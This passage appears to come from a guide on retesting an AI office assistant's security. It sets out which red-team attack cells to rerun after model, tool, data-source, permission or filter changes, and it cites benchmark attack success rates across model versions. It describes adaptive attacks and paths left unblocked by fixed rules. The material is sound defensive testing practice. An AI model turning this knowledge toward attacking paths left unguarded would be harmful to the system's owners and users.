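A test result describes one configuration, so it becomes less reliable as that configuration changes. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one developer reports that it may repeat red-team assessments periodically, or after changes to infrastructure, application code or threats. This wording doesn't commit the developer to repeating them. An owner needs a firmer rule that specifies which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

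For the office assistant, with its four sources, five actions and six types of technique, the rule could look like this:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version or setting | Every cell in which the model's behaviour decides the outcome, with new attacks as well as old ones |
| New tool | The new column in the grid (4 pairs, 24 cells), and chains in which the tool could help another one do harm |
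| New data source | The new row (5 pairs, 30 cells), and combinations with existing sources |
| Wider permission for an existing tool | That tool's column, and any other action that could now expose the same data |
| New filter, system prompt or policy | The attacks that the old version stopped, then an adaptive attack on the new version |
| Newly published technique | That technique on every path that a fixed rule doesn't block |

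After any of these changes except the last, the tester should also rerun the assistant's ordinary tasks, because a change that improves security may stop the assistant from doing them.

A newer model can be easier or harder to attack than the one it replaces. On FrontierBreach, the attack success rate fell from 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for its later Grok 4.7, but rose from 31.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An owner who moved from K3 to K3.1 Pro and kept relying on the old test would probably have underestimated the risk. Replaying attacks written for K3 might not have revealed the increase.

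Test results for fixed rules stay valid longer. The payment software doesn't rely on the model, so the payment column of the grid stays blocked when the model is replaced. That result is no longer valid once someone changes the payment software, gives the assistant another way to pay, or lets it edit the supplier list.

A provider may, without the owner's knowledge, replace the model behind a name, change a default setting or start sending some requests to an older model. The owner can ask the provider to fix the model version and to give notice of changes. If the provider can't do that, the owner may be able to detect a change by running a small set of attacks and ordinary tasks against dummy accounts every night, though this won't measure how much the risk has changed.

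People inside the company also change the configuration, and might give the assistant access to another shared folder without thinking of it as a security decision. The owner can keep a record of the tested configuration, including the folders and contacts the assistant could reach, and compare it with the live system each week. When the two differ, the owner can mark the affected cells as untested until someone has repeated the attacks.
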